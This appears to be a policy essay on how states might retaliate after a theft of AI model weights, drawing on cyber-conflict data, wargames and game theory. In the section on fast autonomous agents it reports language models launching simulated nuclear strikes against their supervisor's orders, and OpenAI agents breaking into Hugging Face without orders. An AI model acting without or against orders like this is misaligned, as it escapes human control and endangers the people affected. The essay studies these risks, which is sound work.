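Replies tended to match the first operation in severity and rarely exceeded it. Of the 35 more serious replies, 25 came from the United States, which also has the most valuable models to steal. Those 25 were responses to repeated Russian and Chinese operations. American operators typically watched the intruders' networks before striking at a specific threat.

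Espionage drew little retaliation. Disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic) and degradation (damaging a network or what it controls) drew more, though most of it was low-level. A victim that responded to a theft of weights by sabotaging data centres would be moving from espionage to a kind of attack that has drawn retaliation more often.

Sabotage is also unlikely to make the thief back down. Only 11 of the 272 operations seem to have led to even a temporary political concession, and in each case the attacker also used other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

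A later version of the dataset extends to 2020 and contains 433 incidents. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports that 61% were espionage, 28% disruption and 10.7% degradation. On a severity scale from one to ten, where ten means mass deaths, a few incidents reached five or six and none scored higher. The share that won concessions fell to 2.8%.

These figures come from public reports, even for American operations. If a government retaliated in secret and nobody found out, it would wrongly appear restrained in the dataset. The reply counts also leave out sanctions, indictments and other responses outside cyberspace. The compilers also have to judge which operations were replies to earlier ones, which is hard when two rivals hack each other all year.

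The totals depend heavily on what researchers include. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the dataset's standard coding rules with the curated lists that others use. Heidelberg University's *Heidelberg Cyber Conflict Dataset (HD-CY.CON)* covers almost the same years as the DCID but has 1,265 incidents, partly because it includes attackers and victims that are not states. EuRepoC, a later database, has a version arranged by pairs of states, so an incident that hit five countries can appear five times. A reply rate calculated from HD-CY.CON or EuRepoC could differ a good deal from one in three.

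### When states responded with force

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) states that cyber conflict has so far escalated within cyberspace but not beyond it. Writers on the subject usually cite two exceptions. In August 2015 an American drone strike in Syria killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who worked for the Islamic State. In May 2019, after stopping a cyberattack by Hamas, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed the group's hackers. The United States and Israel were already fighting these groups with conventional weapons, and neither group could retaliate as a major power could. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a cyberattack would lead to armed conflict between nuclear powers at peace.

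The largest known thefts of government data led to much milder responses. In 2015 the United States discovered that intruders had taken personnel and background-check records on more than 21 million people. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and expressed some admiration for the operation. The Obama administration imposed no public penalty on China for the theft. In April 2021, after Russian intelligence entered American government networks through SolarWinds software, the Biden administration expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. The sanctions were also for other Russian conduct. Russia expelled ten Americans. Both cases resemble weight theft in that the intruder copied secrets on a large scale, but a thief could also use a stolen model to write software or look for flaws in other networks.

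Destructive operations have not drawn a military response from another state either. NotPetya, malware that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion. The United States responded with sanctions and, later, indictments. After Iranian hackers attacked its government systems in 2022, Albania considered asking its NATO allies for help under Article 5, the alliance's mutual defence clause, but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

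Sabotage has led to retaliation in kind, though not always against the country responsible. In 2012, two years after researchers discovered Stuxnet, hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company, and others flooded the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran for both attacks, and many analysts see them as partly a response to Stuxnet. A government that sabotages a rival's data centres might therefore provoke attacks on its own banks or an ally's oil company.

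A record without military replies is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that none of the 433 incidents led to one, and that each had the same independent chance *p* of doing so. The probability of getting through all of them without a military reply is

(1 − *p*)⁴³³

This drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.7%, so a higher risk per incident would be hard to reconcile with the record. But only about 46 of the incidents were degradation, the category that covers sabotage, and for those the same calculation can't rule out a risk of up to about 6%. Few officials would knowingly accept a one-in-16 chance of military conflict with China to recover a few months' lead. The true risk may be far lower, but there have been too few cases to show it.

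### Why states have held back

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. Breaking into an important network takes a long time, so a leader who wants to hit back hard within a week may have nothing ready. The effects are usually limited and hard to predict, and using an intrusion to cause damage often means losing it as a source of intelligence. Secrecy also lets the victim play down what happened.

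The Lonergans think these same properties can help calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane in 2015, a wave of traffic knocked Turkish bank and government websites offline, according to Valeriano and Jensen's Cato Institute paper. In both cases a cyberattack seems to have replaced a more violent response.

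Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of subversion, offered a different explanation in a 2021 article. He argued that hackers face a trilemma, in which improving speed, intensity or control usually makes the other two worse. NotPetya had intense effects, but its creators lost control of it, and it even hit Russian companies. On this account, much of what looks like restraint reflects the difficulty of cyber operations, and states would do more damage if they could do it quickly and precisely.

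If Maschmeyer is right, the restraint may not last. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes the modest results of past operations to three characteristics and expects AI to affect each of them. He expects the biggest change to be an end to the shortage of human experts, which has been the main limit on what hackers can achieve. A dataset that ends in 2020 can't show how states behave once that shortage eases.

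Valeriano and Maness have argued for another explanation, that states avoid extreme cyberattacks because they fear a military response. Reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable called their theory of cyber restraint important, but one of them, the political scientist Jon Lindsay, questioned whether the part about fear was consistent. That part is also hard to test, because the data don't include attacks that fear prevented.

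Restraint was also partly a choice. Under rules that President Obama issued in 2012, several agencies had to review American offensive cyber operations carefully, and officials tried to keep the effects limited and non-lethal. The Trump administration loosened those rules in 2018. Valeriano and Jensen, whose figures others often cite as proof that cyberspace is stable, warned at the time that more aggressive operations could change how rivals behave. They feared a spiral in which each side thinks it is defending itself. Later years have not clearly confirmed their prediction, but it makes the calm up to 2016 weak evidence that an operation the older rules might have stopped would not escalate.

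Jason Healey and Robert Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations relieve pressure when relations are fairly calm, and that most of the evidence comes from such times. They argue that the incentives can reverse in an acute crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to strike and may lose its access to the other's networks if it waits. An intrusion that officials would have dismissed as spying a year earlier can then look like preparation for war. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* also questions whether cyber operations calm crises that involve military forces, and considers how unpredictable the operations' effects might be.

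Long exchanges become much more likely if states reply more often in a crisis. Suppose every operation, including every reply, has a one-in-three chance of drawing a further reply, which is close to the rate in the 272 cases. The chance of at least three replies in a row is then (1/3)³, or about 4%. If a crisis doubles the chance of each reply to two in three, this rises to (2/3)³, or about 30%. The doubling is hypothetical, because nobody has measured the rate in a severe crisis between nuclear powers, but it shows how Healey and Jervis could be right even though the historical average is low.

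The state of relations at the time could therefore matter as much as the operation a government chooses in response to stolen weights. Disabling a Chinese data centre during a quiet month might lead to a protest and some hacking in return. During a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officers might take the same outage for the start of a war.

### What survey experiments found

In a survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) asked Americans how their country should respond to an attack, and randomly varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with military force after a cyberattack, even when the damage was the same. Kreps and Schneider describe this reluctance as a firebreak, a gap that stops a fire from spreading. The reluctance conflicts with the American government's stated position that its response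 depends on an attack's effects and not on the means.

Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin (2023) varied more details of the scenario: the means of attack, the damage, and how covert the attack was, measured by how soon and how confidently officials identified the attacker. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the damage, and covertness had the strongest influence on it.

This finding applies to the invented case, where the victim needs three months to name the thief. A slow, uncertain inquiry would put the government under less public pressure to retaliate than immediate proof would. Publishing strong evidence quickly, whatever its other benefits, may create demands for retaliation that the government can't easily control.

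Ryan Shandler and colleagues (2022) showed about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel invented television reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks on infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, mainly by making viewers angry. Hedgecock and Sukin's result on damage came from different stories and questions, so neither study disproves the other, but together they leave it unclear how much the damage matters. A theft of weights kills nobody immediately, so if Shandler's team is right, the public might barely react until someone used the stolen model to hurt people.

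Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, combined surveys with crisis simulations. Fifth Domain reported that the participants came from the United States, Russia and Israel. When participants could respond to a military crisis in many ways, they more often than not chose cyber options that would calm it. Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations offer "a valuable escalatory offramp".

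A cyberattack can serve as an offramp only when the likely alternative is worse. In these scenarios, and in the 2019 drone case, that alternative was military force. After a theft of weights, the likely alternatives are a diplomatic protest, sanctions or watching the thief, and sabotaging a data centre would be more escalatory than any of them.

Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results, one from political elites and one from the public, and found that researchers tend to exaggerate the difference between the two groups. This weakens the common complaint that surveys ask people who will never make the decision. A more serious problem is that respondents answer alone in a few minutes, after reading or watching a simplified account, while officials argue with colleagues, see secret intelligence and know they may have to deal with the consequences. None of these experiments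 asked about a stolen AI model either, so they are better evidence of how much political pressure a president would face than of what the president would do.

### Crisis games about cyberattacks

Exercises put people closer to a real decision. One of the largest, by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023), had 580 players, whose teams faced a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a secret way to attack the enemy's nuclear command network, and some knew that their own network might have a weakness. Teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. This was a greater danger than fear of the weakness, which did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons first. A government that has just stolen a model with exceptional hacking skills could easily become overconfident in the same way, and so could the government it stole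 the model from.

A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes three wargames in which experts handled crises at home and abroad at once. They agreed that domestic recovery came first, and doubts about who was responsible held back retaliation. They disagreed about whether the American public needed to see a sharp response. One participant argued that it had to be visible, because "Nobody's gonna know about it" if the government responded with a covert or cyber operation. Secrecy makes a cyber operation less likely to escalate but also less useful to a president who wants to look strong, which could push a government towards more dangerous options. However, the researchers expected fear of rapid escalation to restrain players more against a near-equal power than against a weaker one such as Iran.

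Games can also show when a threat has worked, which is hard to see in the historical record. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a game called Tantalus in which players choose a move, receive any threats from other players, and can then change their minds before the move is carried out. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, the researchers could see what each player would have done without the threat. They acknowledge that players in an artificial setting may not behave as real policymakers would.

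Booth and Reddie think the usual ideas about deterrence fit cyberspace poorly. States can't demonstrate a cyber weapon without helping others defend against it, and a victim often can't tell whether an intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. Operators who break into a rival's data centre just to look for stolen weights would leave the rival with the same doubt.

### Exercises on advanced AI

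RAND has run a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which participants advised an imaginary president. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

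The participants' advice depended on what they believed about the technology. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants also had to judge whether the claims about China's timetable and the company's system were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

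After a theft, two advisers who have seen the same intelligence could recommend opposite responses because one expects AGI within a year and the other doesn't. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had a similar problem. Smith and colleagues reported that the players' plans depended on whom they blamed.

RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise comes closer to the subject of stolen weights. In its six runs, players faced a Chinese AI system that was better at cyber operations than anything the United States had. They reportedly favoured an aggressive response and wanted to disrupt the Chinese model or acquire it, which would be theft if done without permission. If American players chose theft when they were behind, Chinese officials could plausibly reason the same way today, and Washington would find it harder to treat the theft as an outrage that justifies sabotage. The players were also reacting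 to a rival's superiority rather than to a theft, which suggests that the gap in ability may drive the response more than how the gap arose.

A longer-running game, Intelligence Rising, has produced similar results. Teams play governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI", and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They also observed that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI without stopping it, and make the situation less stable. These conclusions are the informed impressions of people who ran the games, and don't establish how often each outcome occurs.

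In that game, the player who falls behind is the one who uses force. After a theft of weights, the thief is more likely than the victim to be behind. Sabotage that sets the thief back by eight months or more could put it in the same position as the players who attacked.

No published exercise appears to have centred on a confirmed theft of weights and the victim's response to it. The nearest are probably the games that helped shape the story in AI 2027, but they were not published as data. The RAND exercises are better evidence of how officials reason than of how a crisis would end. Girven's post for RAND describes 52 runs of nine scenarios, with each run lasting about two hours, and says the goal was "not prediction but preparedness". Two hours is long enough for officials to make a first recommendation, but too short for the second thoughts, leaks and calls from allies that would follow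 in the months after a real theft.

Exercise designers also choose a crisis that will produce an interesting discussion. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticizes AI companies for rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack. He says that for 30 years American cyber policy has treated catastrophe as inevitable, and journalists have treated the scenarios themselves as evidence of the threat. His criticism is fair when exercises are used to estimate how likely a crisis is, but it applies less when they are used to find out what officials would disagree about or wish they had prepared.

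The exercises and the historical record differ most in their stakes. In most of the 433 incidents, the victim lost documents or the use of some computers, and could tolerate the loss. Players in the AI exercises hear that the balance of power may shift within a year, and some conclude that waiting is too dangerous. They also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, which may make them bolder than real officials. The historical record is therefore the better guide if officials regard the stolen model as one more large loss of secrets, but the exercises are better if they think the model will decide which country leads the world.

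Governments could improve this evidence cheaply. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend more wargames on AI and cyberattacks and more AI expertise inside government. A useful next game would begin with a theft of model weights, give the victim incomplete evidence and less and less time to respond, and have people who know the Chinese government well play China's side. Governments could run it dozens of times, randomly varying how much the thief gains and how good relations are between the two countries, to see whether either changes what players do.

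## Why weight theft might escalate differently, and how to limit the risk

Governments may show less restraint after a theft of weights than they did after past cyber espionage, because the thief keeps benefiting from the model while officials argue. The two governments involved may also believe that whichever of them leads in AI will dominate the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, presents theft as a way for a rival to keep pace with an American project instead of attacking it. If Chinese leaders think this way, an American response that cancelled the benefit of a theft and made another one impossible could make an attack more attractive to them.

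### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose a successful operation against the thief is worth 1 to the victim and a serious conflict would cost it 50. Acting then pays on average only if

added risk of conflict × 50 < 1

so the operation must raise the risk of conflict by less than 2 percentage points. The 50 is an invented figure, and is far too low for a nuclear war. If the conflict would cost 1,000, the limit is 0.1%.

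Doubt about the culprit lowers the limit. At 82% confidence, which officials had in the invented case before they learned that the hacking tool had leaked, the operation is worth only 0.82 on average, and the limit falls to about 1.6%. Even this is too generous, because it treats an attack on the wrong state as merely useless. Such an attack would damage an innocent country, turn it into an adversary and give it a legal right to respond. If *c* is the victim's confidence and *w* the cost of hitting the wrong state, the limit becomes (*c* − (1 − *c*)*w*)/50:

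| Confidence in the culprit | Mistake costs nothing | Mistake costs 1 | Mistake costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 82% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 64% | 1.3% | 0.6% | Never pays |

The officials were 64% confident after they learned of the leak. At that level, if a mistake would do twice as much harm as success would do good, the operation would do more harm than good on average, even with no risk of conflict. The limits in the table are also calculated for an operation that is certain to work. If it has a 50% chance of working, the limits in the first column halve.

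Doing nothing can be dangerous too, and the calculation should allow for that. If leaving the model with the thief carries a 1% risk of conflict, a government that is sure who the thief is could accept a total risk of up to 3% from an operation against them.

This arithmetic is easy, but officials can't measure the risk that goes into it. The record of past cyber operations is too short to rule out a 6% chance that a destructive operation would provoke a military response. Not every military response would become a serious conflict, but the true risk of one could easily be above or below these limits. An official who is sure an operation passes the test is relying on a judgement about the rival's leaders.

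### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

After a theft, the victim's spies will probably break into more of the rival's networks to find the stolen copies and learn who has them. The rival may discover the intruders without knowing what they came for.

*Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise by CSIS, an American think tank, in which leaders would have faced this kind of doubt. Members of two House committees played the American side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. The scenario was a Taiwan crisis in the summer of 2027. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, from ports and railways to the AI software that manages freight. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. CSIS points out that American leaders would spend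 those days working out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking.

CSIS compares the agent's moves with those of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that kept long-term access to American power, water and transport systems. American analysts interpreted that access as preparation for disruption in a crisis. Chinese analysts who found American intruders in a large data centre would have little reason to interpret the intrusion more charitably, even if the intruders only wanted to find a stolen file. The exercise was about attacks, and Americans designed both sides of it, so it can't show how often such a misreading would happen.

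The victim's government could lower the risk by privately telling the thief's government that it is only looking for the stolen model, and by keeping its operators out of power grids and military command networks so that their behaviour matches the message. But a state preparing an attack would say the same thing. A warning also reveals that the victim has access to the thief's networks, which gives the thief time to move the copies. It is therefore most useful after the thief has found the intruders, when the victim has no secret access left to protect.

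### The closing response window

In the invented case, the victim is ready to act after four months, with half of the thief's benefit still to come. By month six only a quarter is left, so an operation that was worth 1 in month four is worth 0.5, and by the break-even calculation the risk it can justify falls from 2% to 1%. Officials should therefore become more cautious as time passes. But those who know that the remaining benefit shrinks every week will feel pressure to act before it is gone, and a last chance tends to make people less cautious.

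A thief that expects an operation against its copies also has a reason to hurry. It may use the model for everything it can before the operation comes, including hacking that it might otherwise have put off, and it may start automated research without the safety checks it had planned.

The responding government can relieve this pressure by starting with effects it can reverse, such as a short interruption of service at the site running the model. A mistake then does less lasting damage, so officials can act sooner and on weaker evidence. However, a short interruption does little to deny the thief use of the model, and the data centre's staff can't know on the first day that their machines will come back. The responding government may not be sure either, since equipment that stops suddenly doesn't always restart. Telling the thief that the outage is temporary would reassure it, but would also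 reveal who caused the outage.

A government could also decide before any theft how much of the window must remain for it to consider an operation. Once less than that remained, it would stop trying to deny the thief the benefit and concentrate on defence, prosecution and its own next model. A president could ignore such a rule, but would at least have to explain why.

### Data centres that serve civilians or the military

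The data centre that runs the stolen model may also serve banks, hospitals and the army. Whoever attacks it may care only about the model, but a general whose supply software stops working during a crisis may conclude that an invasion is about to start.

Some military computers may also serve nuclear forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme to connect data from all the armed services and use AI to interpret it. The programme also aims to integrate nuclear command and communications into the same strategy. If other countries do something similar, an attacker will find it harder to be sure that a military computer has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

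Rival states could agree not to attack certain targets, such as hospitals, payment systems and nuclear command. Even a vague agreement would help, because it would give both sides a way to show restraint. But a thief could put the stolen model in a protected building, and the victim would then have to leave it alone or break the agreement.

Checking what software runs in a building is very difficult. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could measure the neutrons a missile's warheads gave off to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument can do this for software. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so verification would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets. Their paper is in a collection for RAND and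 Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*).

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products and exclude companies that refused. The scheme could help a careful attacker avoid a hospital's computers, but it would be much less useful for locating stolen weights, because a thief has no reason to label them.

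### The victim's own data centres

The victim's data centres are also exposed to attack. The United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, and China has 14%. If each disabled one of the other's sites with 1% of the world's capacity, the United States would lose about 1.4% of its own capacity and China would lose about 7%.

That might favour the United States, which gives China a reason to refuse an exchange on those terms. China could disable several American sites for each one it lost, or attack something that would hurt more, such as the ports and freight software in the CSIS exercise. Either choice would widen the conflict. American planners who expect a reply of the same size and kind are probably assuming that China will respond in the way that suits the United States.

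Resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover quickly, limits the harm without requiring the rival's consent or proof of who attacked. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however the race goes, rather than to win it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

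A government that has prepared in this way is under less pressure to respond quickly, which is useful when it isn't sure who stole the model. But spare data centres and protected power supplies take years to build. The rival may also mistake them for preparations to attack, because a country that can survive retaliation can attack more freely. MAIM, the deterrence proposal of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), depends on mutual vulnerability, which these defences would weaken.

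### Fast autonomous agents

If both sides use AI agents to attack and defend networks, an exchange could go through several rounds before anyone senior hears about it. Fujimoto and Benz review two sets of experiments that give some cause for concern. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models make decisions for imaginary countries, with options ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and most occasionally chose extreme violence. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that better reasoning did not remove the problem, and that models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

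These models are all old now, and playing a head of state in a text simulation is very different from defending a network. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without orders, is closer to the real danger. An agent searching for stolen weights could also break into a foreign system without orders, and the other government would have no reason to believe it was an accident.

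The obvious safeguard is human approval. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary said after the Shenzhen summit in November that both leaders had agreed to require it for major military operations. The pledge is useful, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The pledge might not cover an operation against one data centre, especially if a spy agency carried it out. Neither country can check whether the other is complying.

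Approval can also become a formality. If a team of agents proposes 500 actions in an hour, a person reviewing them all has about seven seconds for each. A commander can more realistically approve a list of targets, the effects allowed on each and the conditions under which the agents must stop. The agents would still have to handle situations nobody foresaw. A sensible rule would let them act alone on the victim's own networks, where speed matters most and mistakes do little diplomatic harm, but require a person's approval before they change anything on a foreign network.

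### Pressure from the public and the industry

A government may also act because people demand it. IFP, an American think tank, warned in a 2026 report on automated AI research that if serious harm appeared, leaders and the public would demand action, and the resulting measures could be badly thought out. Its example is a proposed ban on AI data centres. News that a foreign state had stolen the country's best model could have a similar effect, particularly if clear evidence of who did it came out quickly.

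The AI industry would have reasons to favour both escalation and restraint. A developer whose weights were stolen would rather talk about the thief than about its own security, and sanctions on Chinese companies would help its sales. But it owns or rents the data centres that China might attack in retaliation. Many of its staff may also want restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

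Keeping the theft secret while officials decide reduces the pressure, but the secret may not last. The developer's staff, its lawyers, outside investigators, allied spies and European regulators could all know within a week or two. If the story leaks after months of official silence, the government will look as if it was hiding a failure, and may feel it has to respond more forcefully than it would have at first. A safer approach is to have prosecutions, chip controls and better protection for the remaining laboratories ready to announce, though these would not satisfy people who want to see the thief suffer. IFP recommends that American agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, which would give a president something useful to expand.

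### Root's model of sabotage

Most of these limits work only if both sides keep to them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to examine whether they would. The two players are the United States and China, and the simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma that they play once. Root finds that mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Invented payoffs show how that can happen, with the American payoff first in each cell:

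| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and nothing by cooperating. Sabotage is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Mutual sabotage is therefore the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, even though they get a total of 2 from it and would get 6 if both cooperated. A victim that regards the theft of its weights as sabotage is already in the right-hand column, where the other side has sabotaged and retaliating is the better choice.

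Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the competition less stable. The possibility of preemption does so because a player that expects an attack gains by striking first, and the other player knows this.

The result for repetition is more surprising, because repetition usually helps. A player that sabotages today can lose the other's cooperation for good. If *T* is the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival, *R* for mutual cooperation and *P* for mutual sabotage, this threat can sustain cooperation when

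chance of another round ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs in the table, that is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one in three. If sabotaging a cooperative rival also wins the race to a decisive weapon, and so is worth 20 instead of 4, the required chance rises to 17/19, or 89%. Repetition therefore does little to support cooperation if leaders think the next round could be the last one that matters. Officials who believe a stolen model will bring the thief to AGI within the year are in roughly that position.

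Root's last version includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the spread of dangerous models to others. As these risks accumulate, they could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. In the table, suppose that each act of sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by 2, perhaps because a laboratory under attack neglects safety. Against a cooperative rival, sabotage then brings 2 and cooperation brings 3. Against a rival that sabotages, sabotage brings −3 and cooperation brings −2. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does, and the same is true for any reduction above 1. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier model in which cooperation similarly becomes possible if the risks outweigh the gains from being first.

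*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result. Its model has a "suicide region", where both players race to deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by it, because coming second looks even worse. The two results differ largely over whether one side's restraint makes it safer. Holding back reduces the danger if sabotage itself creates it, but achieves nothing if the rival will create the danger anyway. The paper argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the incentives to race unchanged.

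### Testing the assumptions

Root's result depends heavily on the size of the prize, and there are good reasons to think the prize is smaller than many leaders suppose. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI would not enable a state to destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's weapons in a first strike, or to defend itself perfectly. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep computers off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual strike. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might prove too expensive or unworkable. If the prize is 4 instead of 20, repeated play can keep the peace much more easily.

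Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe. If a president is convinced that the thief is about to gain a decisive weapon, Fearon's argument won't lower the risk unless someone persuades the president of it. Miles Brundage also warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Governments could reduce this danger cheaply by getting sceptical assessments of AGI's military value before a crisis.

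In a repeated game, the threat of punishment also supports cooperation only if each player knows what the other did. Mueller points out that cyberattacks and covert sabotage can be hard to attribute, which weakens any threat to punish them. The threat is also weaker when governments can't see much of a rival's projects, which is a common objection to MAIM, though Barnett and Scher think governments could improve that visibility.

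Sarah Kreps believes this kind of uncertainty is the main danger. She argues that a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI makes miscalculation more likely, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage disagrees, because speed already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Brundage seems to have the better case on weight theft. Haste helps explain why the laboratories are poorly protected, and a government that has just had a model stolen is unlikely to become more open.

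Finally, Root's players can only cooperate or sabotage, whereas real governments have other choices. Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project: make it likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or reward the rival for leaving the project alone. Players can't offer rewards in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but a real victim could offer to share safety research or relax a chip control if the thief accepted limits on how it used the model. Rewarding a thief would be very damaging politically and might invite more theft, but it could still do less harm than a conflict.

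### How Beijing describes the threat

China's public statements suggest that it already sees American AI as a weapon. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in the journal of the country's internet regulator that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen warned of countries that could quickly find many software flaws, automatically link them into attacks and endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

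Chen's fear is reasonable, although the head of a spy agency has an interest in raising the alarm, and Chen did not discuss China's own hacking. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, had given a similar warning about frontier models in June.

An official who shares Chen's view could regard the theft of Mythos as self-defence, since a ministry with the weights could look for security flaws in Chinese systems before the Americans exploited them. The same official would probably see an American operation against a Chinese data centre as the attack Chen predicted. American officials reason similarly. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks.

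The day after Chen's article appeared, the Chinese regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which names loss of control over AI as a core risk. The framework is only guidance, but loss of control is one of the shared dangers that could make cooperation rational in Root's model.

### What the two governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in September (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

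At the end of the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for what the White House called "SI incidents" and the Chinese government called "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The two militaries are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, although Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found that the Chinese statement gave little detail.

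The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but it isn't clear from public reports whether it took place. Neither announcement explained what counts as an incident. A model that escapes its developer's control surely would, but it is much less certain that Beijing would take a call about its own spies. Bessent said that spying allegations connected with the chip company Nvidia did not come up when the two presidents met in Shenzhen, so even a warm relationship may not make the subject easier to raise.

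Earlier crisis lines have a mixed record. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking also provided for a hotline, but the hacking resumed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A line is useful only if someone with authority answers it, and Chinese officials may prefer to wait until the leadership has settled on a position. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore recommends that the two countries develop a habit of talking before they need to.

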